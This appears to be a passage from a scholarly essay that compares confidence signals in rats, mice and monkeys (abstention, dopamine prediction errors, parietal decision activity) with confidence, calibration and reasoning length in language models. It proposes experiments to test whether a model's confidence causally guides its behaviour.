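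Qwen's confidence threshold for answering was far from optimal. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.6, the best policy is to answer whenever confidence is above 60%. Under this scoring, Qwen's policy would have averaged 0.65 points per trial, compared with 0.92 for answering every question.

Kumaran and colleagues describe Qwen's abstention policy as near-optimal. It agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that abstains when the logit difference is smallest. Much of that agreement comes from how often both abstain. Two unrelated policies that each abstained on 87.7% of trials would agree on about 78% of them. If the rule abstained as often as Qwen did, the 8.4% of trials on which they disagreed would include about a third of the trials Qwen answered. "Near-optimal" therefore fairly describes how accurate Qwen's answers were for the number it gave, but not its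 decision to answer so few trials.

The experiment also can't show that the logit difference caused the abstentions, since the researchers didn't change that difference. It supports only the weakest of the three claims, though it supports that claim strongly.

### Changing an answer after advice

Abstaining is only one way to act on low confidence. A person who doubts an answer may also look for more information or change their mind, sometimes just after choosing. The rats could similarly abandon a choice by leaving the water port early, but they couldn't switch to the other side.

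Giving a model advice lets researchers compare its changes of mind with an ideal observer's. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives an independent opinion. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 84%. If the adviser disagrees, the two opinions cancel and its confidence should fall to 50%. The two changes are the same size in log odds. If the model gave disagreement twice its proper weight, its confidence in its original answer would fall to 30% and it would switch answers.

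*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, departed from this ideal in two ways. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. They also gave much more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it. Together, these biases can make a model keep its answer in one conversation and change it easily in another.

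A model's first answer affects its second only if the prompt still includes it, so researchers can measure confidence without the model remembering its earlier judgement. Kumaran and colleagues point out that this is impossible with people. A person may stick to an answer partly because they remember giving it, so human changes of mind are an imperfect comparison.

These biases make it harder to show that confidence controls revision. A model that drops a correct answer after criticism may have had little confidence in it, or may be giving the criticism too much weight. To separate the two, researchers should measure confidence before giving the advice and hold the adviser's stated accuracy constant. If confidence matters, the model should switch more often when its initial confidence was lower, though this would still be a correlation. Gemma 3's accuracy rose when it answered trivia questions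 a second time in the earlier experiment, so some of its revisions were useful, but this doesn't show that low confidence caused them.

### How to run a cleaner causal test

1. Record the model's answers, their probabilities and a separate confidence rating, using prompts that never mention abstaining.
2. Find a direction by comparing activations for high- and low-confidence answers. Match the two groups on difficulty, the option chosen and whether the answer was right.
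3. Steer with this direction on new questions, still without an abstain option. It should change the rating and how strongly the model favours its answer over the others, but seldom change the answer itself.
4. Give the model its original answer and let it commit or abstain in a separate step. Change the symbol for abstaining from trial to trial, so that an effect on one symbol can't pass for an effect on confidence.
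5. Reverse the rule on some trials by telling the model to choose a certain symbol only when it is sure. Pushing towards high confidence should now make that symbol more common. Check first that the model can follow the reversed rule without steering.
6. Repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size, and with a direction that separates cautious from bold writing.
7. Steer at an early layer and, at a later one, restore activity along the confidence direction to its normal level. If confidence carries the effect, most of the effect should disappear.
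8. Try the same direction on another behaviour, such as changing an answer after advice of known accuracy.

If the fourth step succeeded and random directions had little effect, that would show that the direction influences abstention. The reversed rule matters more for the strongest claim, because a general reluctance to abstain would not make the model choose the symbol for "sure" more often. Restoring the activity tests the route itself, although it could also remove other information that lies along the same direction. If steering also changed many of the answers, its effect would be more like that of applying current to the monkeys' visual cortex than that of silencing the rats' orbitofrontal cortex.

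## Confidence in learning and in dopamine signals

When an animal opts out or waits, it uses its confidence in the choice it is making or has just made. Confidence can also affect later choices, because it determines how surprising an outcome is. If an animal was nearly certain it was right, it learns little from a reward, but a reward for a choice it doubted should change what it expects next time.

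### How confidence changes what an outcome teaches

Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, describe this kind of learning with three equations:

predicted value = confidence × learned value

prediction error = reward received − predicted value

new learned value = old learned value + learning rate × prediction error

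The learned value is the reward the animal expects from a correct choice of one option. In the table, this value starts at 1, the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Outcome | Confidence | Prediction error | New learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | +0.05 | 1.005 |
| Correct | 0.60 | +0.40 | 1.040 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.940 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.905 |

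A learned value of 1.04 is slightly too high, since the reward for a correct choice is never more than 1. But if confidence is well calibrated, such changes in the learned value cancel out over many trials. At a confidence of 0.60, the average prediction error is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. Overconfidence makes the animal undervalue the reward. If it is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, the average error is −0.15, and the learned value drifts down to about 0.84.

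The learned value affects the next choice. The animal picks the option with the higher predicted value, so if "left" is now worth 1.04 and "right" is worth 1, it will choose left whenever the probability that left is correct exceeds 0.490, instead of 0.500. After a reward for an easy choice, the threshold moves only to 0.499. Either shift can change the next choice only if the stimulus is nearly ambiguous. The equations therefore predict that a reward will bias the next choice most when both the rewarded choice and the next one are hard.

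### Past rewards and the next choice

Lak, Hueske and colleagues found this pattern in six datasets from four laboratories, covering mice, rats and people (*Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, 2020). In one experiment, well-trained rats sorted odour mixtures that ranged from a pure odour to a 55:45 blend. After earning a reward for a hard mixture, they tended to go to the same side again if the next mixture was also hard. A reward for an easy mixture had little effect.

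A slow drift in preference could produce a similar result. A rat that favoured the left for twenty trials would earn several rewards there and keep going left without learning from them. But a drift should show up just before a reward as well as just after it, so the researchers subtracted the bias on the trial before the reward from the bias on the trial after it. The effect of difficulty remained (p = 0.003). Their learning model reproduced this effect only when prediction errors depended on confidence. A version without confidence predicted that easy and hard choices would have about the same effect, and a simple habit of repeating rewarded choices didn't fit the data either.

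The mice that Lak, Okun and colleagues tested behaved the same way, even though each stimulus appeared on a random side and repeating a choice could only reduce the water they earned. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* reports a similar effect in mice that judged sounds. Rewards for difficult sounds influenced the next choice more than rewards for easy ones, and outcomes after short sounds influenced it more than outcomes after long ones.

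*Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* (Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues, 2020) collected confidence ratings in a moving-dot task and found that people were more likely to repeat choices they had been confident about. The equations predict the opposite, but only when people learn whether they were right, so the two needn't conflict. A tendency to repeat confident choices could also exist alongside learning from rewards.

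A more serious limitation of the rat experiment is that the researchers sorted past trials by the difficulty of the mixture, not by the rat's confidence on each trial. A rat that had learned its average success rate for each mixture could have produced the same pattern. Brain recordings are better evidence that learning uses information about the particular choice.

### Dopamine before and after feedback

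Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to influence other cells. Short bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons resemble a reward prediction error. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) examined whether these bursts reflect confidence in monkeys judging moving dots. Even when the stimulus stayed the same, the neurons' response to the dots predicted trial-to-trial changes in accuracy before the monkeys began to report their choice. A response that reflected only the average reward for each stimulus could not predict these changes. The neurons' response also reflected the size of the coming reward.

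*Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* (Liebana, Fritsche and Lak, 2024) reports that strong motion made the neurons fire more while the dots were visible but less when the reward arrived. This matches the table, in which a reward produces an error of only +0.05 after a confident choice and +0.40 after a doubtful one.

The mouse experiment also included interventions. A striped patch appeared on the left or right at varying contrast, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Correct choices earned 2.4 microlitres of water on one side and 1.2 on the other, and the side with the larger reward switched without warning every 50 to 350 trials. Lak and colleagues fitted their equations to the mice's choices and compared the estimates with neural activity.

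The researchers recorded 1,566 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and focused on 241 with clear responses around the time of the wheel movement. Predicted value accounted for 88% of the variation in these neurons' average responses. In five mice, they also measured the combined activity of dopamine neurons. Predicted value accounted for 83% of the variation in the dopamine response to the stimulus, and prediction error accounted for 97% of the variation in the response to the outcome. These figures describe averages, so the fit on single trials was probably weaker.

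Next, they suppressed the prefrontal area for 0.45 seconds from the start of the stimulus. This didn't change the choice on that trial. But when they did it throughout a block of trials, the mice favoured the richer side more strongly than in other blocks. The equations can explain this. If suppression lowers the predicted value from 0.95 to 0.75, a reward of 1 produces an error of +0.25 instead of +0.05, so the mouse learns more from it. Suppressing the area at the time of the outcome had no effect.

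Activating dopamine neurons when the stimulus appeared changed neither the current choice nor learning. When both sides gave equal amounts of water, activating the neurons at the outcome made the mice favour the side paired with activation, and suppressing them made the mice avoid the side paired with suppression. This shift took about eight trials to develop. Liebana and colleagues note that evidence about the stimulus period is mixed, because manipulating dopamine fibres in the posterior striatum did affect decisions about sounds in another experiment.

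Newer recordings from rats broadly agree but are weaker evidence about confidence. Wilod Versprille, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Reflect Confidence*, measured dopamine in 12 rats that reported whether a light had flashed. Before feedback, dopamine stayed high when the rat was about to be right and began to fall when it was about to be wrong, even on trials without a flash. Making the flash shorter or adding a distracting light increased the response to reward. However, the researchers did not measure confidence directly and assumed that fast responses were confident ones. The effect of speed on the dopamine pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.09).

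### Confidence or expected value

These experiments only partly separate confidence from expected value. Dopamine and prefrontal activity in the mice both rose with the size of the reward, which should not happen if they signaled confidence alone. At a given contrast, both were also lower for errors than for correct choices, whereas a signal based only on the stimulus and the reward should be the same for both. They are best described as reflecting the expected value of a particular choice, which depends partly on confidence.

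The average activity of dopamine neurons alone can't show whether an animal was unsure of its choice or expected a small reward. But Liebana and colleagues report that some dopamine neurons in the monkey recordings encoded uncertainty about the decision, while others encoded the expected size of the reward. A large enough sample of neurons might therefore distinguish the two.

Dopamine also tracks beliefs unrelated to judging one's own choice. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, mice received rewards in blocks of trials, with the reward size fixed within each block. Dopamine responses rose steadily with reward size on the first trial of a block but not on the second, which suggests that the first reward had changed what the mouse believed about the block it was in.

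The interventions don't isolate confidence either. In the account that best fitted the effect of prefrontal suppression, predicted value fell by the same amount on every trial. Removing information about confidence would instead eliminate the difference in learning between easy and hard choices. If every choice had a confidence of 0.8, for example, a reward of 1 would produce a prediction error of +0.20 whether the choice had been easy or hard. The interventions are therefore good evidence that predicted value and prediction error affect learning, but the evidence that confidence contributes to them is still correlational.

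This matters because confidence and expected value call for different corrections. Suppose one judgement is hard, with a confidence of 0.7, and another is easy but is rewarded only 70% of the time when correct. Both have a predicted value of 0.7. If no reward comes, the animal probably misjudged the hard stimulus, but it was probably unlucky with the easy one. A learning system that has only the predicted value can't determine whether to revise its judgement or its estimate of the odds. Mixing these two kinds of trial and measuring what animals change after each would better test whether they learn from confidence itself.

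### Weighing feedback within a conversation

Feedback during ordinary use can't change a language model's weights, but it can affect the model's later answers in the same conversation. If the model weighs feedback by its earlier confidence, being told it was wrong should change those answers more when its confidence had been high.

Researchers can test this with a rule that the model has to learn from feedback, such as an invented boundary between two categories of symbol.

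1. Have the model classify a symbol, and record the calibrated probability of its answer. Don't ask for a confidence rating in the same conversation, because the model could then use the written rating.
2. Make three copies of the conversation. In one, tell the model that its answer was right. In another, tell it that the answer was wrong. In the third, use a neutral message.
3. Give every copy the same new symbol, close to the first. Measure how far each kind of feedback shifts the answer-logit difference towards the category the model chose before, compared with the neutral copy.
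4. Repeat this with many symbols at the same distance from the boundary, and fit

 shift = b₀ + b₁ × feedback + b₂ × confidence

Feedback is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". If the model's earlier confidence does not affect the shift, b₂ should be close to zero. If the shift is proportional to the prediction error, b₂ should equal −b₁. For example, with b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5, "right" shifts the next answer by +0.025 after a confidence of 0.95 and by +0.20 after a confidence of 0.60. "Wrong" shifts it by −0.475 after a confidence of 0.95.

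Researchers can copy the conversation to observe how the same model, in the same state, responds to different outcomes, which they can't do with animals. The feedback has to be informative about the new symbol. In the mouse task, a well-informed observer would have ignored the difficulty of the previous trial, so a model that did the same would be behaving sensibly.

A large effect of criticism isn't enough to pass. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that some models give too much weight to advice that opposes their answer, which could make b₁ large even if confidence had no effect. A negative b₂ would be better evidence, but researchers would still have to change the model's confidence before the feedback to show that confidence caused the difference.

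### Confidence as a training reward

During training, developers do change the weights. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring program grades each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. The size of the change depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = score of this answer − average score of the group

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets a question right 95% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of about +0.05 and a wrong one about −0.95. At a success rate of 60%, the advantages are +0.40 and −0.60. These match the numbers in the table of prediction errors, but they don't require any confidence signal inside the model. The average score used to calculate them comes from grading many answers to the same question and is the same for all of them, so it measures how hard the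 question is for the model, not how confident the model was in any one answer.

Other methods use the model's confidence as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) review work from 2025 and 2026 that rewards a model for being certain, or for spreading less probability over alternative outputs. They credit confidence-based rewards with improving the match between confidence and accuracy. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that rewards from a model's own signals help at first but can harm performance as training continues. The gains were also limited for models already trained to follow instructions.

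An example shows why such gains can run out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 questions. On 30 others, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If training rewards certainty until the model always gives the answer it used to give most often, accuracy rises to 70% and then stops rising. The model then gives every answer with full confidence, including the 30 wrong ones, so its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. A model can therefore become more accurate while losing a useful confidence signal, though this example doesn't explain why performance would later fall.

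Rewarding accurate confidence avoids this incentive. Liu and colleagues mention methods that train on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, stating 0.60 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.95 gives 0.36.

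Liu and colleagues use confidence in a less direct way. Their models attach a confidence score to each sentence they write. The researchers estimate the model's underlying confidence from how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated samples, and count a sentence as faithful if the two values are close. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and the accuracy of that prediction determines an extra factor:

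Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

When an answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences are faithful, so its measured faithfulness is 0.75, and that part of the advantage is 0.20. If the model predicts a faithfulness of 0.75, Z is 1 and the 0.20 doubles to 0.40. If it predicts 0, Z is 0.44 and the 0.20 rises to 0.29. Other parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration and format.

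The researchers trained each model on 2,000 questions from one set and tested it on ten sets. The table shows average results for the two largest models. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and a lower Brier score is better. The Brier score here compares accuracy with the model's consistency across samples, not with its stated confidence.

| Model | Added training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
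|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without the extra factor | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the extra factor | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Without the extra factor | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | With the extra factor | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The extra factor made both models more faithful. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure matches the result for Qwen, whose faithfulness had fallen slightly under ordinary training. For Llama, the improvement was 9%, and the Brier score was worse than without the extra factor. Liu and colleagues also report that the models got better at predicting their own faithfulness as training went on.

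A faithful score can still be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. A model that repeats the same false claim in nine samples out of ten, and gives it a confidence of 0.9, is perfectly faithful. The researchers normally chose training questions using the model's ratings of its own performance. In one comparison they chose questions at random, and Qwen's faithfulness still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23. The method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, which doesn't show that the model has any further information about its mistakes.

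### Whether it matters who reads the signal

A mouse's brain uses its own prediction errors to change later choices. In reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, a separate training program adjusts the model's weights based on the model's prediction about itself, so it seems natural to say that only the mouse corrects itself.

One could reasonably argue that this difference is unimportant. The circuits that make the mouse's choice don't carry out the whole update either, since the teaching signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. We still say that the mouse learns, because we count those neurons as part of it. If we counted the training program as part of the artificial system, that system would also use confidence to learn, and Shea's account, which judges a signal by how the rest of the system uses it, would then apply. Engineers decide where a model ends and its training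 program begins, and the same computation could run on either side of that boundary.

The argument is strongest when the model supplies the signal. In Liu and colleagues' method, the model's prediction about itself changes what it learns, and removing that part of the training made a measurable difference. The argument is weaker for ordinary group averages, which the training program calculates from its own grading. Even with metacognitive feedback, the training program has to compare the model's prediction with many other samples, which the model doesn't have when it answers a user.

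The boundary matters more once developers release the model, because the training program is no longer attached, whereas a mouse goes on learning from its outcomes. Even if confidence helped to train the model, the model might respond to a user's correction in the same way whether it had been sure or guessing. Running the three-copy test before and after metacognitive training would show whether the training also changes how a model learns from feedback within a conversation.

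## Differences between primate circuits and transformers

A language model can pass the same test as a monkey and still work differently inside. As noted earlier, a deterministic model has no internal noise, and its weights stay fixed during use. A transformer, the type of network inside these models, also differs from a monkey's brain in how it handles time and feedback, how researchers find signals in it, how it learned to report confidence, and what consequences it faces for errors.

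### Decision time and the length of reasoning

Evidence takes time to build up in a monkey's brain. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues tracked this buildup on single trials by recording up to 203 LIP neurons at once while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*). Activity began to reflect the motion about 0.2 seconds after the dots appeared, then wandered up and down as a running total of noisy evidence should. When the dots had no overall direction, the monkeys typically took more than 0.6 seconds to respond.

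A transformer that answers directly has no decision time in this sense. If it has 60 layers, it takes 60 steps to produce its answer, whether the question is trivial or impossible, so it can't use a slow decision as a sign of difficulty, as people seem to do. This weakens the inference that a model's confidence combines evidence and time in the way Kiani and Shadlen proposed for monkeys.

Reasoning models can vary the number of steps, because each token they write takes another pass through the layers. Their wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models on four benchmarks and found that the typical wrong answer came after 1.33 to 4.79 times as many tokens as the typical right one. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found that length separated right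 answers from wrong ones about as well as verbal confidence did. Length was still informative among maths problems that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult.

Devic and colleagues argue that answer length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. On 500 open-ended maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four models that reasoned first and 0.878 for four that didn't. Althoubi attributes the different result to answer length varying much more on open-ended maths than on the multiple-choice and factual questions that dominate the earlier study. Length also transferred poorly to other benchmarks, where its AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.22.

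The length of a model's reasoning is not a general measure of doubt, because the relationship between length and performance can reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better with longer reasoning when they had to extract causal relationships from real-world text.

Training can also create part of the link between length and error. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides an answer's advantage over its group by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.6 gets a penalty of 0.006 per token if it has 100 tokens but 0.002 if it has 300, so training penalises long mistakes less per token. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without this division. On TriviaQA, wrong answers were on average 2,051 characters longer than right ones with the division and 311 longer without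 it. But length predicted errors slightly better without the division (AUROC 0.68 against 0.64), so this bias doesn't explain why length is a useful signal.

Even where the length of a model's reasoning predicts errors, it may not measure the time to a decision. The monkeys in these recordings responded as soon as they had decided, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often rechecked its work several times after reaching the right answer. Researchers could estimate the decision time better by cutting the reasoning off at many points and finding when the model's answer stops changing.

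Models also tend to produce longer reasoning on problems that take people longer to answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks, but warns that these don't show that people and models use the same algorithm. Both could simply spend longer on harder problems.

The more important question is whether the model uses the length of its reasoning to estimate its own confidence. Kiani and colleagues prolonged people's decisions without changing their accuracy, and found that the extra time affected their certainty. In the closest equivalent for a model, Braun and colleagues had Gemma 4 answer 24 simple questions, such as what colour snow is. They inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting into its reasoning and checked that its preferred answer stayed the same. An internal signal of doubt, read at the end of the reasoning,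 changed modestly and then levelled off.

This suggests that padding alone has a limited effect on that signal. However, the researchers did not ask the model how confident it was, and counting is not deliberation. An experiment closer to the human one would insert an argument for the rival answer and then a rebuttal that cancels it. If stated confidence fell while accuracy stayed the same, and equally long irrelevant text had no such effect, that would suggest that prolonged deliberation lowers the model's confidence. A negative result would be less informative, because Kiani and colleagues don't know whether their finding extends to slower, more complex decisions even in people.

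The change in a model's uncertainty during reasoning may be a better counterpart to accumulating evidence than the length of the reasoning. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that token confidence rose more towards the end of the reasoning when the answer was correct, and rose less or fell when it was wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used the shape of the uncertainty curve to predict whether answers were correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

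### Feedback within a decision

Cortical areas usually get signals back from the areas they send signals to, so an emerging choice can affect how the brain processes evidence that is still arriving. Neurons within an area also excite one another in loops, which can keep a signal going after its input ends. Zylberberg and Shadlen measured how long a tenth of a second of extra motion affected LIP neurons. They suggest that different amounts of looping could explain why the effect vanished almost at once in some neurons and persisted in others.

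In a transformer, layer 40 can't send anything back to layer 10 while the model is processing a token. At the next token, layer 10 can read activations from earlier tokens, but only those at the same depth. A result from layer 40 can reach layer 10 only if it affects which token the model writes, because that token then becomes input to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 18 bits of information, far less than the thousands of activations used to compute it.

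Within a single token, a transformer has no feedback from late layers to early ones, so an evaluation that forms in the late layers can't change the early processing of that token. This weakens any inference from monkeys that a model's confidence can influence its choice while the choice is still forming. The evaluation can still influence later tokens, however. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced confidence information from the middle layers at one token to higher layers at a later one. The lack of feedback therefore doesn't rule out a second-order evaluation after the answer.

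Written reasoning partly makes up for the missing feedback, but it puts the information in text that others can read. If a model writes "this could also be Sugeno" and then gives a low rating, another model could infer the same doubt from the text. To test whether the original model's confidence reflects private information, researchers could give its reasoning to a different model and ask that model to predict whether the answer is right. The original model's confidence would have to improve on that prediction.

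People and artificial networks differed in the contrast experiment by Xue and colleagues, possibly because the networks lacked feedback. The experiment didn't vary feedback, so it can't confirm this explanation.

### Single neurons and directions

Physiologists traditionally describe one neuron at a time, by what makes it fire, while researchers studying language models usually look for a direction across many activations. A neuron is part of the brain, but a direction's weights are chosen by a researcher, which weakens the inference that the direction is a component the model uses.

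The newer parietal work narrows this gap, because its signals are weighted sums too. Steinemann and colleagues found that a single weighted sum of LIP activity could represent the decision variable. A decoder trained on activity 0.45 seconds after the motion began predicted the choice at other times almost as well as decoders trained for those times. The team got much the same signal by averaging only the neurons whose response field contained one of the targets, about 15% of the total. Individual neurons therefore still help explain what the sum means.

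The tuning of single neurons can also change between tasks. When Zylberberg and Shadlen sorted their LIP neurons into groups using separate halves of the trials, 89% fell into the same group both times. But the differences between the groups did not appear when the monkeys only remembered a location or watched the dots without making a decision.

A similarity of 0.25 between two directions would be much stronger evidence of overlap in a large model than in the LIP recordings. The LIP directions for choice and correctness had this similarity, but each session included only about 20 neurons of the relevant kind, and two random directions in 20 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.18. With 5,000 activations, the typical similarity between random directions is about 0.01. Noise in the fitted weights can make two directions look less similar than they are.

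A good remedy is to identify the signal without using the result it is supposed to predict. Zylberberg and Shadlen chose their neurons using a separate eye-movement task. Braun and colleagues took a similar approach with language, using no information about which answers were right. They started from words for doubt and certainty, worked backwards to the directions in the model's internal activity that would make each word more likely, and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions.

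In the three models Braun and colleagues tested, the signal from these directions had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. When they combined it with the average uncertainty of the reasoning tokens and compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, so the combined signal wasn't just a measure of length. A standard decoder trained on right and wrong answers scored 0.75 to 0.81 on the benchmark it was trained on, but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. Braun and colleagues also report that steering along their directions made models hesitate on simple questions. Given this kind of evidence, the fact that a direction is spread over many units is a weak objection.

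### Where the report comes from

Monkeys learn to bet because good bets earn them more to drink, and they have no descriptions of confidence to imitate. Language models learn from human writing, in which experts say "certainly" and people facing obscure questions say "I think". A model could learn to reproduce these patterns without assessing its own answer. Its fluent statement of confidence is therefore weaker evidence of an internal signal than a monkey's bet.

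Reasoning models write many hedging phrases, but the number may mostly reflect how much they write. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in answers by Qwen3-8B. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he removed the effect of length.

Post-training can make reports better or worse. Devic and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems, then tested it on ten other sets of questions. The table gives average AUROCs.

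| Training | Verbal confidence | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.618 | 0.558 |
| After GRPO | 0.559 | 0.585 |
| After GRPO without dividing by length | 0.569 | 0.591 |

Verbal confidence got worse on all ten sets with both methods, possibly because the training rewarded right answers but not accurate ratings. However, it improved on average in four 32B reasoning models that other developers built from Qwen2.5. Those models differed from the earlier ones in size and training, so we can't tell which step helped. Evaluators should therefore test the finished model, since results from an earlier version may no longer apply.

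Post-training can also affect confidence based on logits. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Temperature scaling can often correct this.

Whether a model reasons before answering can affect its uncertainty signals, even if its weights stay the same. Althoubi combined six signals to predict correctness and found that the coefficient for the answer's log probability was +0.129 when Qwen3-8B answered directly and −0.176 when it reasoned first. Althoubi concludes that a higher probability predicts a wrong answer when reasoning is on, but the negative coefficient doesn't establish this. It reflects only what the signal adds to the other five, so a higher probability could still predict a correct answer when used alone. The sign also didn't reverse in the 32B version.

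A model's report on its own answer can be much less informative than its internal signals, so a poor report doesn't show that the model has no better signal. When Braun and colleagues asked Gemma 4 whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.73 for their internal doubt signal. The model was shown its answer but not its reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

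Researchers can look for a confidence signal before training a system to report one. Zylberberg and Shadlen could predict from LIP activity whether monkeys' choices were correct, even though the monkeys had never learned to report confidence. Researchers could examine a language model in the same way before post-training. To test its reports, they could train the model to bet using arbitrary symbols, reward it only for the outcome of each bet, and then see whether it bets well on new tasks. Knowing human phrases for confidence would be little help in choosing between two meaningless symbols, although the model could still have learned from text which questions people find hard.

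### Hunger, effort and lost time

The monkeys in these experiments work for a drink and lose time when they make mistakes. In the task Zylberberg and Shadlen analysed, an error delayed the next trial by up to three seconds. Time also affects the decision itself. Steinemann and colleagues found that LIP activity rose even when the dots had no overall direction. They attribute this to an urgency signal that makes the monkey decide even if the evidence stays weak. This signal is thought to reflect the disadvantage of taking longer.

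Suppose a monkey gets one drink for each correct answer. It is right 70% of the time after looking for half a second and 75% of the time after a full second, and every trial takes another two seconds. It gets 0.28 drinks per second by deciding early and 0.25 by waiting, so it has a reason to decide early even though it will be less accurate. A model instructed only to be accurate has no such reason to stop.

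This difference weakens inferences about control, because a poor abstention threshold may mean only that the model isn't rewarded for a better one. It barely weakens the evidence that a signal predicts errors, because that evidence doesn't depend on payoffs.

Instructions may be a poor substitute for penalties. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two OpenAI models six reasoning tasks at three effort settings. The setting made almost no difference to how closely the length of the models' reasoning matched people's response times. Hu and Wang infer that the match comes from training. If so, training is also the natural place to introduce stakes, by penalizing the model for errors and for each extra token. Researchers could then increase the token penalty and see whether the model stops sooner on problems where more reasoning rarely helps.

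Thirst matters in the monkey experiments mainly because it makes the animal care about the payoff. A language model doesn't get thirsty, but if training makes it respond to payoffs in the same way, the remaining difference is whether anything feels at stake. The betting data don't measure that in monkeys either.

### When the differences matter

How much each difference matters depends on whether the claim is about what confidence does or about what kind of system has it.

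| Difference | If function is enough | If recurrence or biology is required |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Matters for claims that time informs confidence | Matters little in itself |
| Feedback | Matters if an evaluation has to change earlier processing | Can be decisive |
| Neurons or directions | Matters little once a direction works on new data | Matters if the signal has to be in living cells |
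| Origin of the report | Matters greatly for verbal confidence | Raises no further problem |
| Stakes | Matter for claims about control | Matter if confidence has to serve a body with needs |

The main functional argument against requiring feedback is that a network without loops can produce the same outputs as one that has them. Suppose 100 units update one another five times before giving an answer. Five layers of 100 units, with the same connections repeated between layers, would match the looped network's answer on every input, so the two would score the same on any test of error prediction or betting.

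Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, so its defenders would reply that the two systems still differ, because only one has causal loops. Recurrent processing theory also ties conscious perception to feedback. Butlin, Long and colleagues count recurrence as an indicator of consciousness, but they look for it in the algorithm instead of the hardware. By that standard, a transformer that writes a token and reads it back might have some recurrence, though this loop is much narrower than those in the cortex.

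Loops also let a brain keep updating when the evidence is unclear, whereas the five-layer copy can make only five updates. A model that answers directly lacks this flexibility, but written reasoning restores some of it.

People who think felt uncertainty requires biology can argue that a monkey's bets are better evidence of it than a model's, because monkeys share our ancestry and much of our brain structure. A model is trained on our writing, which could lead it to behave as we do without having similar states. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before saying that a model feels unsure. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a model can detect its own errors, because the definition of that ability doesn't require living cells.
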